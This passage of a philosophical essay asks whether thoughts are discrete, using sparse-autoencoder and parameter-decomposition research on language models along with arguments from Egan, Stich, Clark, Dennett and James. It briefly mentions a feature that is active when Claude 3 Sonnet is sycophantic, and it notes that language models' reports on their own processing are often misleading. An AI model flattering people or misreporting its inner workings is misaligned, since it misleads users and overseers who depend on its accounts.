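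The penalty makes the autoencoder understate how strong features are. Suppose the vector contains an entry at strength $s$, and the entry's direction has length 1 and overlaps no other active direction. Assigning it strength $f$ adds $(s-f)^2 + \lambda f$ to the loss, which is smallest at $f = s - \lambda/2$, or at $f = 0$ if $s$ is below $\lambda/2$. The autoencoder therefore understates every strong feature by $\lambda/2$ and omits any feature weaker than $\lambda/2$. Some later designs replace the penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. This removes the understatement, but the researcher must decide in advance how many entries may be active.

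Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried several dictionary learning methods more powerful than the autoencoder before settling on it. They chose it partly because it takes less compute, but they also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the language model itself cannot access. An autoencoder's encoder takes weighted sums and applies a ReLU, much as a feed-forward sublayer does, so the two should be about equally good at reading a superposed vector. If only a long search can extract a content, the next layer cannot use it, so it is a poor candidate for an occurrent thought.

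The entries, also called features, come without labels. To label one, researchers collect the passages of text that activate it most strongly, and a person or a language model describes what the passages have in common. They can check the description by having a language model use it to predict how strongly the feature will activate on new text.

### Early results

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its feed-forward sublayer. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 entries most closely.

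One of the autoencoder's features responds to Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98 per cent of those on which it is strongly active. No neuron in the network responds mainly to Arabic. When the team deleted the feature by subtracting its term from the activation vector, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they set the feature to its highest observed value, the model produced Arabic script after a list of numbers. The autoencoder was trained without the model's outputs, so the match between what activates the feature and its effect on those outputs is evidence that the model uses it.

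Two further checks tested whether the features come from the text rather than the model. In a second transformer, trained from a different random starting point, the method found an Arabic feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the Arabic feature in the first transformer. In a transformer with shuffled weights, the method found many features for single tokens, but the researchers could make little sense of the others.

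The team measured how much of the sublayer the dictionary captured by replacing the sublayer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The model kept 79 per cent of the improvement in prediction that the sublayer provides, or 94.5 per cent with the largest dictionary.

Seven months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. They trained three dictionaries, of about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream at the middle of the model. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, 65 per cent of the features were dead, meaning that they stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million working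 features.

The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. In every language the team tried, it was on average the most active feature in the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article. It also responded to images of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the team held it at ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The team had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well passages fitted the feature's description, and those that activated it strongly were rated a good fit. The feature also responded weakly to similar bridges and other landmarks. The team found it harder to measure whether a feature responds every time its concept comes up.

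Another feature responds to errors in computer code. It was active on a misspelt variable name in three programming languages and on attempts to divide by zero, but inactive on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers increased its strength, the model invented an error message for correct code. When they set it to minus five times its maximum, the model predicted what faulty code would have printed without the fault. This resembles Henry forgetting only where his keys are. But the encoder never produces a negative strength, so the researchers had put the model in a state that no text would cause. Deleting a feature, as with the Arabic one, is a fairer test of whether one content can disappear alone, though how far either intervention disturbs other contents is a separate question.

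The researchers chose these examples because they are easy to interpret. In a random sample, features were still easier to interpret on average than neurons. For 82 per cent of a random subset of features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Templeton and colleagues also acknowledge that their dictionaries are incomplete and that they lack a rigorous way to test whether the features capture the model's computation.

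### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly tried to fix known faults. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, note that researchers still debate whether sparse autoencoders find a model's genuine features, and point to several proposed remedies. One is the nested dictionary of Bart Bussmann and colleagues (2025). Large dictionaries tend to split a broad feature into many narrow ones. In a nested dictionary, the first entries must rebuild the vector without the rest, which keeps some features broad. Also in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained sparse dictionaries to reproduce what feed-forward sublayers compute, and traced how the active features in one layer produce those in later layers.

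Methods for labelling features have also changed. Liu and Deng object that describing the passages that activate a feature leaves out how the feature affects the model's computation. They treat a feature as having two parts, encoder weights that read from the residual stream and a decoder direction that writes to it. Comparing each part with the model's representations of words gives a label without any example text. For instance, one feature in Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and similar words.

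By Liu and Deng's criteria, which require a feature's associated words to form a tight cluster, only about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma models they studied had a clear meaning on the output side. In Llama-3.1-8B the share rose from almost none in the early layers to more than half in the last. The exact figures depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose, and a feature may have a meaning that no cluster of words expresses. Other features seem to serve the model's internal work, such as directing attention from one token to another, and have no obvious counterpart among the things a person might be thinking. Even a perfect dictionary of features would therefore include some that are not thoughts.

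Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that is active when the model is being sycophantic. Chalmers points out that a person can flatter someone without having the concept of flattery in mind, so the feature may reflect a trait of the model rather than something it represents. He also suggests that many features may correspond to concepts, such as Rwanda or sadness, whereas a thought has a proposition as its content. He allows that some features may correspond to whole propositions, but rules out that every proposition has its own feature. For most thoughts, then, a dictionary of features could at best supply the parts, and something else would have to combine them.

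### Erasing a feature and erasing a sentence

The comparison with the word processor is imperfect. At any moment, a memory address holds part of one sentence, so a careful deletion leaves every other sentence exactly as it was. In an activation vector, all the contents share all the entries, so deleting feature $i$ by subtracting $f_i d_i$ changes nearly every number in the vector. The other terms of the sum keep their strengths, and the readings of those features tend to become more accurate because the deletion removes the interference from feature $i$.

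Radio is a closer analogy. The signals of many stations add up to a single voltage in an aerial, and the voltage at any moment doesn't belong to one station. Yet one station can go off the air without silencing the rest, because a receiver can pick out each frequency. If radio broadcasts count as separate, the fact that contents share units is little reason to deny that they are separate too. Doubt remains about how precisely contents can be separated, because the directions in a network in superposition overlap more than radio frequencies do.

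Chalmers guesses that the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet has somewhat over 10,000 numbers per token. For a rough calculation, suppose it has 10,000 and that 300 features are active at strength 1 in random directions. The combined interference in any one reading is then about $\sqrt{300/10000}$, or 0.17. A rule that counts a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5 will be wrong about one time in 500. The largest dictionary had about 12 million working features, nearly all of them inactive at any moment, so this rule would produce more than 20,000 false alarms alongside the 300 features really present. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would cut the false alarms to about one, but the rule would then miss more than a quarter of the features that are present.

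Even when few contents are active at once, it is hard to tell which ones they are if a very large number could have been. Trained networks can do this better than random directions would allow. The weights an encoder uses to detect a feature need not match that feature's direction. In a replication published with the Bricken paper, Neel Nanda found that the two typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.5. He suggested that they differ because this avoids interference from similar features. The later layers of a language model could learn to do the same. How well they do so is an empirical question, and it affects whether a thought that is present in the sum is also available to the rest of the system.

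Reconstruction error is a second difficulty. If a dictionary explains 65 per cent of the variance in a vector, its features leave out the other 35 per cent. The full state is $h = \hat{h} + r$, where $\hat{h}$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction and $r$ is the error, and only $\hat{h}$ is divided into separate features. Some of $r$ may be noise, and larger dictionaries reduce it, but some may be content that doesn't take the form of a few active directions.

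For activations, the burden of proof that Ramsey and colleagues placed on their critics is therefore partly met. There is evidence that each of a language model's active concepts has its own term in a sum, and that removing a single term has the expected effect. The evidence is best for strongly active, easily named features. It leaves open whether other dictionaries would work as well as this one. If they would, this dictionary's entries may be units of the method rather than of the model.

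### The same repair for weights

The common reply to the 1990 argument is that occurrent thoughts are discrete and standing beliefs are not. Chalmers, following the usual division, places occurrent attitudes in a network's activations and dispositional ones in its weights. The sparse-feature view seems to support the reply's first claim but not its second, because if activations can have hidden discrete parts, so can weights.

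Beckmann and Queloz point out that a feature becomes evident through a model's activations but lies in the weights and biases that dispose parts of the model to respond. A dictionary of active features is therefore an indirect guide to lasting dispositions. However, being disposed to recognise the Golden Gate Bridge is closer to having a concept than to believing something about the bridge. To find separate beliefs, researchers would have to divide the weights themselves.

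Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits a network's weights into components, each with a value for every weight in the network. Training has three goals: the components should add up to the original weights, each input should need only a few of them, and each component should be as simple as possible. To find the components that an input needs, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each contributes to the output (its attribution). It then reruns the network with only the top contributors and penalises any change in the output.

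The method was expensive and sensitive to its settings. Later in 2025 Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey replaced it with stochastic parameter decomposition. This writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each term responds to one direction in the input and writes one direction to the output. An associative memory, which adds up terms $y_k x_k^{\top}$, has this form, with one term for each stored pair. For a given input, small auxiliary functions assign each term an importance between 0 and 1. Training then shrinks the terms by random amounts, as far as zero if their importance is 0, while requiring the output to stay the same. A term therefore counts as idle on an input only if removing all or any part of it would leave the output unchanged.

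Both methods recovered the correct mechanisms in small networks where the researchers already knew them. In a network like those Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition, the first method found a separate component for each feature, although the features shared dimensions. It also separated the functions of a network that computed more functions than it had hidden units, and it captured a computation spread over two layers in a single component. The stochastic version recovered such mechanisms more accurately and worked on slightly larger networks. These networks are all much simpler than a language model, so the results don't show that either method could isolate a single fact in one.

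Success on that scale would answer an argument that Ramsey and colleagues made in 1990. Some critics had suggested that a standing belief is a network's disposition to produce a certain activation pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that in a distributed network one such disposition is inseparable from another. They saw no obvious way to interpret the claim that a network's disposition concerning proposition q did, or did not, play a part in its response to proposition p. Parameter decomposition supplies an interpretation. If one component carries the disposition concerning q, that disposition plays no part in the response to p when researchers can remove the component without changing the response. The question of whether Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel or his belief about the train would then have an answer, even for stored knowledge.

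The condition that one component carries one belief may fail, however. Network A answered correctly about cats' legs without being trained on that question, which suggests that it learned something general about how dogs and cats resemble each other and used it to judge several propositions. A perfect decomposition might divide the network into components that each carry general knowledge of this kind. The network's knowledge would then come in separate pieces, but these would not match common-sense beliefs, and removing one would change several answers at once.

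If researchers find components that match single beliefs, beliefs will turn out to be as separable as thoughts, and the 1990 argument will fail for both. The contrast between thoughts and beliefs would then disappear, but in the opposite way from what the parity view predicts. The evidence as of 2025 still supports a weaker form of the contrast, because researchers had extracted millions of features from the activations of a commercial language model, while the two decompositions of weights had worked only on toy networks.

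## The view that thoughts need no discrete vehicles

The sparse-feature view answers the 1990 argument by finding separate parts inside a network. Several philosophers have replied that nobody needs to find such parts. On their view, saying that someone has two beliefs makes no claim about parts inside the person's head, so no discovery about those parts could prove it wrong. Philosophers call whatever physically carries a content its vehicle, as ink is the vehicle of a written sentence. Thoughts could then be as separate as people take them to be without having separate vehicles.

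Nearly all of these philosophers were writing about standing beliefs. A belief can last for years, and other people learn of it mainly through what the person says and does over that time. An occurrent thought may last a moment and occur alongside other thoughts, so a defence of this view for beliefs may not work for occurrent thoughts.

### What people assume about beliefs

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, agrees with Ramsey and colleagues that people assume something like propositional modularity, and so take beliefs and desires to be inner causes of behaviour. She adds that nobody loses beliefs strictly one at a time, since a man who forgets that he unplugged the phone also forgets that he unplugged something. But she denies that people assume anything about how these states are physically or computationally realised, a position she calls minimalism.

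Part of her evidence comes from children. By six or seven they have the concepts of belief, desire and intention and are good at explaining what other people do, yet nothing suggests that they think a belief must occupy a distinct part of anything. Adults agree closely about who believes what, even though they disagree or know nothing about what beliefs are made of.

Egan also finds a gap in the 1990 argument. Ramsey and colleagues observe that no separate part of their network represents a given proposition, and infer that its representation has no causal role. This inference assumes that only a separate part can be a cause, and she finds no argument for that assumption. A representation spread over many units could have effects as a whole. She argues that it doesn't matter if the theory of networks has no term for that spread-out state. Geneticists, for example, treat a gene as a single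 item that causes sickle-cell anaemia, although the chemical structure that realises the gene may have no special place in biochemistry.

The sickle-cell gene has a distinct physical basis. By 1957 biochemists had traced the disease to one altered amino acid in haemoglobin, and a change to a single letter of the DNA produces it. The example therefore doesn't show that two items can have separate effects when they share all their material, as propositions seem to share theirs in the 1990 network. Egan has better evidence in a very simple distributed network that Forster and Saidel describe. A modeller can add or delete a single representation in it, although no representation has a part of the network to itself.

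Egan sees no reason to explain standing and occurrent beliefs in the same way, and suggests the usual division, with standing beliefs in connection strengths and occurrent beliefs in current activations. Her defence therefore extends to occurrent thoughts, but her description of occurrent beliefs raises a difficulty. She describes them as the beliefs that have effects in a particular piece of behaviour, so an occurrent belief cannot be idle and the causal test does not apply. The test does apply if occurrent states are simply the active ones, as Bartlett proposes. Egan herself retells the example of Alice's two desires and accepts that such explanations identify a cause. She therefore needs to explain what makes one desire the cause when both are active.

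Her minimalism does put some conditions on what happens inside a person. She imagines a robot that behaves just like a human because Martian scientists move its limbs and mouth by remote control. The robot may have no beliefs, and any it has do not cause its behaviour, even if attributing beliefs to it predicts that behaviour well. If inner causes matter to whether a belief produced the behaviour, it is hard to see why they would not also matter to which belief did.

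Martin Davies had offered another argument from connectionism to eliminativism, and it applies directly to occurrent thoughts. Someone who thinks that Oscar is a bachelor can infer that Oscar is unmarried, and can make the same inference about Elmer. Davies held that both inferences must come from one inner state, the thinker's grasp of the concept, and that distributed networks contain no such common state. Egan accepts that one capacity lies behind both inferences, but denies that people have any view about whether one inner state realises it.

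### The evidence from introspection

Bogdan, in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, argues that defenders of propositional modularity face a dilemma. On a weak reading, people who talk of beliefs assume only that some mechanism implements them, as handing over bits of paper implements a payment. Almost any network would satisfy this assumption. On a strong reading, they assume that the mechanism itself contains separate, sentence-like pieces. Distributed networks would conflict with this assumption, but Bogdan finds no evidence that people make it.

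Bogdan argues that the grammar of an attitude attribution is poor evidence about the state it describes. We say that David believes the sand is hot whether David is an adult, a small child or a chimpanzee, and whatever language he speaks. We say that a woman saw the boat, or saw that the boat was approaching, without inferring that she has one kind of vision for objects and another for facts. Bogdan adds that the causal roles people assign to beliefs may not be meant to follow the actual causal paths in the mind.

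Bogdan's remarks on introspection bear most directly on occurrent thoughts, since these are the states people seem to observe in themselves. When he thinks spontaneously, he notices loosely structured associations of half-formed ideas. If that were evidence about the mechanism, he says, it would easily settle the question in favor of connectionism. When he talks to himself, his thoughts do look orderly and sentence-like, but he takes that order to belong to the output and sees no reason to assume that the mechanism behind it is ordered in the same way.

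This suggests that someone who counts thoughts by introspection may be counting sentences instead. If the woman at the bus stop silently says "it's raining" and "the bus is late", she produces two sentences, but she may not have had two thoughts before she put them into words. Bogdan's report covers one person, and he regards introspection as unreliable, so it establishes little about how spontaneous thought is organised. It does weaken the claim that everyone can tell by introspection that thoughts are discrete.

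### Causes without separate parts

In *Dealing in Futures*, the philosopher Andy Clark expects research on the brain to bring quite new accounts of inner representation, but denies that this would count against common-sense psychology. In *Radical Ascent* (1991), a symposium with Stich, he tries to explain how a belief without a separate vehicle can be a cause. He calls his two-step account "dog-legged realism", after a route with a bend in it. The first step is to establish that a being is the right sort of thing to have beliefs, because it grasps the relevant concepts and has a conscious mental life. The second is to identify which beliefs caused an action by asking what would have happened without them.

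In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich states the rule that a belief caused an action if the agent would not have performed the action without that belief. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999, the British emergency number. She would not have dialled if she hadn't believed there was a crash, but she would still have dialled if she hadn't believed that cats have fur. So the first belief was a cause and the second was not, and we can tell this without locating either belief in her brain.

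Stich objects that the rule fails when a person has a second belief that would have led to the same conclusion. Suppose Clouseau believes that the train was out of service and concludes from this that the butler is lying. He also believes that the hotel was closed, but he doesn't use that belief. Had he lacked the belief about the train, he might well have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion. The rule then wrongly implies that the belief about the train was not a cause. Stich points out that people often have several beliefs that would lead them to the same conclusion.

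The problem is worse for occurrent thoughts. In Stich's case, the spare belief would first have to be retrieved from memory, and it might not have been. If both thoughts are already active, no retrieval is needed. Removing either thought leaves the conclusion in place, so the rule counts neither as a cause. If we ask instead whether each thought would have been enough without the other, the answer is yes for both, so neither test identifies which thought produced the conclusion.

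Clark could make the rule stricter by asking whether the conclusion would have come at the same moment and in the same way. If the thought of the hotel would have taken a second longer to lead Clouseau to his suspicion, then the suspicion he had at that instant depended on the thought of the train. But an irrelevant thought can also delay a conclusion by distracting Clouseau, and the stricter rule would count that thought as a cause too.

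### Thoughts as patterns in behaviour

Daniel Dennett avoids the problem by giving up the idea that beliefs are inner causes of this kind. In *Real Patterns* (1991) and elsewhere, he treats them as patterns that an interpreter can find in a person's behaviour. An interpreter who takes the "intentional stance" towards a system assumes that it is broadly rational, credits it with the beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predicts its behaviour from them. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour can be predicted richly and reliably in this way is a believer, whatever is inside it. He counts the patterns as real because an observer who ignored them would predict the behaviour much less well.

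Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, reports that Clark later moved towards this position and rejected the idea that people must regard beliefs as straightforward causes. Clark still required believers to meet some conditions, in order to exclude, for example, a robot that runs on an enormous table of instructions. To grasp a concept, a being must be able to judge that it once misapplied the concept, and must sometimes have conscious experiences involving it. Stich doubts that his cat could meet the condition about mistakes, though his family is sure that the cat has beliefs. He also complains that philosophers, himself included, had been making claims about what ordinary people think without the empirical work needed to settle the question. This complaint also applies to claims about occurrent thoughts.

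The pattern view suits standing beliefs better than passing thoughts. A belief that plaid ties are hideous shows in years of purchases and remarks. The woman at the bus stop may judge that it is raining and move on to something else without doing anything an interpreter could use as evidence. A follower of Dennett could include in the pattern what she would have said if asked. But the question itself may lead her to judge that it is raining, in which case her answer does not show that she had already done so.

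A related defence likewise supports the view for belief but not for occurrent judgements. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* contrasts belief, which need not be all or nothing, with representations, which seem to be either fully present in the mind or wholly absent. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes people who sincerely judge that all races are intellectually equal but are disposed to act as if they were not. He thinks it is not quite right to say either that they have the belief or that they lack it. This is a good reason not to look for a separate inner item for each standing belief. It is not a reason to do the same for occurrent judgements, because the example depends on a definite judgement that conflicts with the person's dispositions.

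### One undivided state or several acts

The most direct denial that occurrent thoughts have separate parts is William James's, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), which long predates connectionism. John Locke and his successors had explained complex states of mind as combinations of simple ideas that stay the same each time they recur. James replied that no one ever has a simple sensation by itself, and that what people call simple sensations are products of attention. He argued that the same objects recur and people mistake this for the same ideas recurring. For example, we take a lawn to be one shade of green, though a painter would need dark brown for one part and bright yellow for another. James held that whenever we think of a fact, we think of it in its present relations, and everything else in mind colours the thought. On his view, someone who thinks of several things together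 has one undivided state, with no separate idea for each thing.

Peter Geach, in *Mental Acts* (1957), took judgements to be separate, countable acts. Much of his disagreement with James is about whether thinking flows or goes by steps. A person who makes one judgement at a time could have many countable thoughts in an hour without ever having two at once, but the Clouseau case requires both thoughts to be active together. If James is right, Clouseau has a single state that represents the closed hotel and the cancelled train, and no part of it is about the hotel alone. Such a state would fail the content test, as the imaginary organism's state beta did.

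James's argument that no state recurs does not establish that thought is an undivided whole. He reasons that every experience changes the brain and every change in the brain changes what it produces, so the whole state can never be the same twice. But part of the state could still recur. In an activation vector, one feature's contribution can be identical on two occasions while everything around it differs. His premise that every experience changes the system also fails for a language model with fixed weights, which goes through the same activations, apart from rounding errors, whenever it processes the same text. We would have to examine such a model to find out whether its active contents form an undivided whole.

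### Behaviour as the evidence for language models

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) make the case for behaviour in the debate about language models. They criticise the common method of listing the features of a belief and then looking for an internal state that has them, usually with a probe. One such list requires the state to be mostly accurate, cohere with other such states, work across different subjects and guide the model's output.

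Friedman and Duede think that the results are too fragile to settle whether a model has beliefs. One probe, trained to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true, failed on negated sentences. Later work found one direction that tracks truth more generally and another that depends on whether a sentence is affirmative or negative. Friedman and Duede's main worry is about acceptance, a state in which someone relies on a claim for practical purposes without necessarily believing it, as a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent. A model that only accepted a claim would pass much the same tests as one that believed it. To tell the two states apart, researchers have to change the evidence and the practical stakes and see which change matters.

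Friedman and Duede raise a similar problem about a model that plans a rhyme. The model selects "hat" to end a line, but the alternative "cat" continues to influence what it writes. Williams, who studied such cases, took this as evidence that the model is not committed to "hat" in the way a person is committed to an intention. They reply that people also keep a fallback in mind and let it shape how they carry out their plan. Both interpretations fit the same finding about the model's internals.

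Friedman and Duede recommend varying a model's instructions, prompts, tools and earlier conversation, and watching what it does. In one experiment they cite, Geng and colleagues asked models for their views on issues such as banning single-use plastics, then observed whether the models chose single-use or reusable utensils. After the models read or discussed more on the subject, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that one can report this result without deciding whether the models have beliefs.

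The method suits standing beliefs, which ought to persist across contexts. An occurrent thought belongs to one context, and changing the context may replace it with a different thought. Goldstein and Levinstein's approach in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) fits this difference better. They look for content in a model's activations rather than its weights, but hold that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act. Behaviour could then help determine whether a model's states are beliefs, while the activations show which contents are present at a given moment.

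### Two active thoughts and one cause

Suppose that Clouseau has both thoughts in mind and that only the thought of the hotel leads him to suspect the butler. What makes that true, if neither thought has a vehicle of its own? A small made-up network can help. As in the earlier two-unit example, let the thought of the hotel point along (1, 1), with strength $f_H$, and the thought of the train along (1, −1), with strength $f_T$, so that they share both units but can each be read exactly. Here are two ways in which the later layers might compute the strength of the suspicion:

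$$\text{hotel-first:}\quad f_H + \text{ReLU}(f_T - f_H)$$

$$\text{train-first:}\quad f_T + \text{ReLU}(f_H - f_T)$$

Both formulas give the larger of the two strengths, so the two networks behave identically whatever thoughts they have. When both thoughts have strength 1, the hotel-first network gets all its suspicion from $f_H$, because the ReLU term is zero. If the thought of the hotel were absent, the ReLU term would rise to 1 and the thought of the train would produce the suspicion instead. In the train-first network, the two thoughts swap roles.

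Clark's rule counts neither thought as a cause in either network, since removing either one leaves the suspicion at 1. Dennett's interpreter could not tell the networks apart. Varying the context would not help either, because the networks give the same output for every input. Clouseau's own account of his reasons would be evidence only if it depended on the route that produced the suspicion, and Friedman and Duede note that language models' reports on their own processing are often misleading. A follower of Dennett can reply that there is no further fact to find, but this means denying something that people ordinarily assume about Clouseau.

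Egan can give a better answer, because she treats thoughts as inner causes. The example supports her, since the hotel thought acts and the train thought stays idle even though they share every unit. But the networks differ only in the routes from the thoughts to the suspicion, and those routes are separate. If a network had merged the two thoughts into one state, as James supposed minds do, there would be no separate routes and no fact about which thought acted. So whether there is such a fact depends on the architecture, and Egan says people assume nothing about that. She also says that only fantastical cases, such as the remote-controlled robot, would clearly show common-sense psychology to be false. A network that merges related contents is much less fantastical, and some of the toy models of superposition already do this.

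Concluding that such a network has no thoughts takes a further step, one that Stich no longer trusted by 1991. If a term refers to nothing whenever its theory contains errors, then hardly anything people now believe in exists. But if a term keeps its reference however wrong its theory is, one could say that phlogiston exists and is what we now call oxygen. In 1990 Stich and his colleagues had expected the right account of reference to lie between these two. A year later he thought that no account was correct for such cases, and that the claim that there are no beliefs probably had no definite truth value. The same would apply to the claim that there are no occurrent thoughts. Whether two active contents have separate routes to a decision is a more definite question, which researchers can investigate in an artificial network.

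## Whether readouts find units or impose them

To find out which of two active contents led to a decision, researchers first have to identify the two contents. In language models they usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of directions. But one activation vector can be the sum of many different sets of directions. Suppose a model is processing a sentence about a blue square. One dictionary has entries for "blue" and "square" whose directions sum to the vector. Another has a single entry for "blue square" that points along that sum. Both dictionaries reconstruct the vector perfectly, but a researcher would count two active contents with the first and one with the second.

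If two readouts rebuild a vector equally well but divide it differently, neither division shows what the model's thoughts are. One of them may still be right, but its accuracy is no reason to favor it over the other. The sparse-feature view therefore needs some reason to think that good readouts agree.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

For some kinds of data, good readouts have to agree. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, consider vectors that come from a dictionary by the rule

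$$y = A a$$

Each column of $A$ is a direction, and $a$ lists the strengths of the directions, at most $k$ of which are nonzero. Someone who has only the vectors looks for a dictionary of the same size that reproduces all of them exactly, again with at most $k$ active directions for each. Hillar and Sommer prove that, under certain conditions, the only such dictionary is $A$, up to the order and scale of its columns. Neither order nor scale affects which contents are active.

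The central condition is that no two different codes with at most $k$ active directions add up to the same vector. The three arrows in a plane meet this condition only if one feature is active at a time.

The dictionary is then unique for a geometric reason. If only one feature is active at a time, every vector lies on one of a set of lines through the origin, and those lines are the directions. If two features are active at a time, the vectors lie on planes, one for each pair. The plane for "blue" and "square" meets the plane for "blue" and "circle" in a line, and that line is the direction for "blue". Hillar and Sommer's proof extends this reasoning to larger values of $k$. The reasoning works because each feature occurs with different features. If "blue" occurred only with "square", an observer could find their plane, but any two directions in it would rebuild the vectors equally well.

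The data must therefore contain enough different combinations of features. One of Hillar and Sommer's guarantees requires $k+1$ random vectors for every possible set of $k$ features. A dictionary of 16,384 entries with 64 active at a time, which researchers have used for a small language model, has more than $10^{180}$ such sets. Hillar and Sommer note that computer experiments have needed less data than their bounds require. But no language model will produce most of these combinations, and some of its features may always occur together.

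Real activations may violate other conditions of the proofs. The proofs cover vectors that are exactly sums of $k$ directions, whereas autoencoders always leave some reconstruction error. The proofs also assume that the size of the dictionary is known. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) drops that assumption but still limits how many features one vector can contain. Above that limit, separating the features becomes much harder and sometimes impossible.

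A unique best dictionary is also of little use if training doesn't find it. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points to the encoder, which only applies a simple function to weighted sums and so is probably too simple to find the solutions that the uniqueness theorems describe. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that autoencoders themselves recover every true feature as the features become extremely rare, provided that no two feature directions have a positive overlap. But a space has room for at most twice as many such directions as it has dimensions, and language-model dictionaries are often far larger than that.

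If the theorems' conditions held and training succeeded, two autoencoders trained on the same vectors would have the same dictionary. Researchers can check whether they do.

### Training the same autoencoder twice

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the output of one feed-forward sublayer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each had 32,768 entries and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in their random starting weights, which depend on a number called the seed.

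The entries of a dictionary have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose paired each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity (the overlap between two directions once both have length 1). They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder directions, and counted an entry as shared if it got the same partner both times with a similarity of at least 0.7. This held for 42 per cent of entries, and for 30 per cent in an autoencoder with 131,000 entries on the larger model Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a typical dictionary's entries matched nothing in the other eight.

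Some of the unmatched entries look like legitimate contents. One responded to abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, and a language model given that description scored 0.865 out of 1 at picking out the right passages. Its partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short strings inside longer words. A researcher who trained only one autoencoder would have found or missed this content by luck.

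Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement between dictionaries in a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders with different seeds on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with a dictionary of 16,384 entries, of which 64 could be active at once. For each entry in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, an entry reappeared in about three quarters of them. About 52 per cent of entries were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. Some of the difference from Paulo and Belrose's result is probably due to the smaller dictionary and the looser test, which compares only decoder directions.

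Gerasimov and colleagues also found that deleting some of the stable entries did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than deleting four times as many unstable ones. They deleted more of the unstable entries because those are active less often. Many of the unstable entries respond to surface details such as punctuation or parts of words. The word "substring" appears in 39 per cent of the automatic descriptions of unstable entries and 11 per cent of those of stable ones. Few people would count a response to a substring as a thought, so the contents that vary most from run to run are often the least plausible candidates for thoughts.

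The unstable entries are not simply noise, however, because those in one dictionary span nearly the same part of the activation space as those in another, though the individual directions differ. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data to show how this can happen. They made 100 known features in a space of 32 dimensions, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane, with eight active at a time. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Hillar and Sommer's condition fails for these 20, since any three directions in a plane allow different codes for the same vector. An autoencoder can find the plane, but the directions it picks within the plane depend on the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that some unstable features in real models may have other causes.

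Even the stable entries do not capture everything in GPT-2's activations. These autoencoders explained about 89 per cent of the variance, so dictionaries that score equally well can miss different contents.

### Readable features in random networks

A dictionary could also contain readable features when the network has learned nothing. Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights and, as Gerasimov and colleagues report, still obtained plausible automatic descriptions of the features. In a similar earlier control, Bricken and colleagues could make little sense of most features. Automatic scoring may be more lenient than human readers. A random network also carries information about which token it is processing, so features that track tokens are easy to describe.

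Gerasimov and colleagues ran their own version of the control by training autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, and again found descriptions with high scores. But hardly any entries reappeared with a new seed, whereas a large share did for the trained GPT-2. So a clear description of a feature is weak evidence that the network has learned to use it as a unit. Reappearance across seeds is better evidence, though not conclusive, because every run uses the same method and may share its errors.

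### Features that combine or disappear

The sparsity penalty can make an autoencoder merge features that the model represents separately. Let "blue" and "square" be directions of length 1 at right angles, both active at strength 1. If each has its own entry, the penalty is proportional to their total strength, 1 + 1 = 2. A single entry of length 1 along their sum rebuilds the same vector with a strength of only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, which lowers the penalty by about 30 per cent. Now suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes as six separate features. An autoencoder with enough entries gets the lowest loss by learning nine, one for each coloured shape. The number of active contents it finds then depends on the penalty and the dictionary size, both of which the researcher chose.

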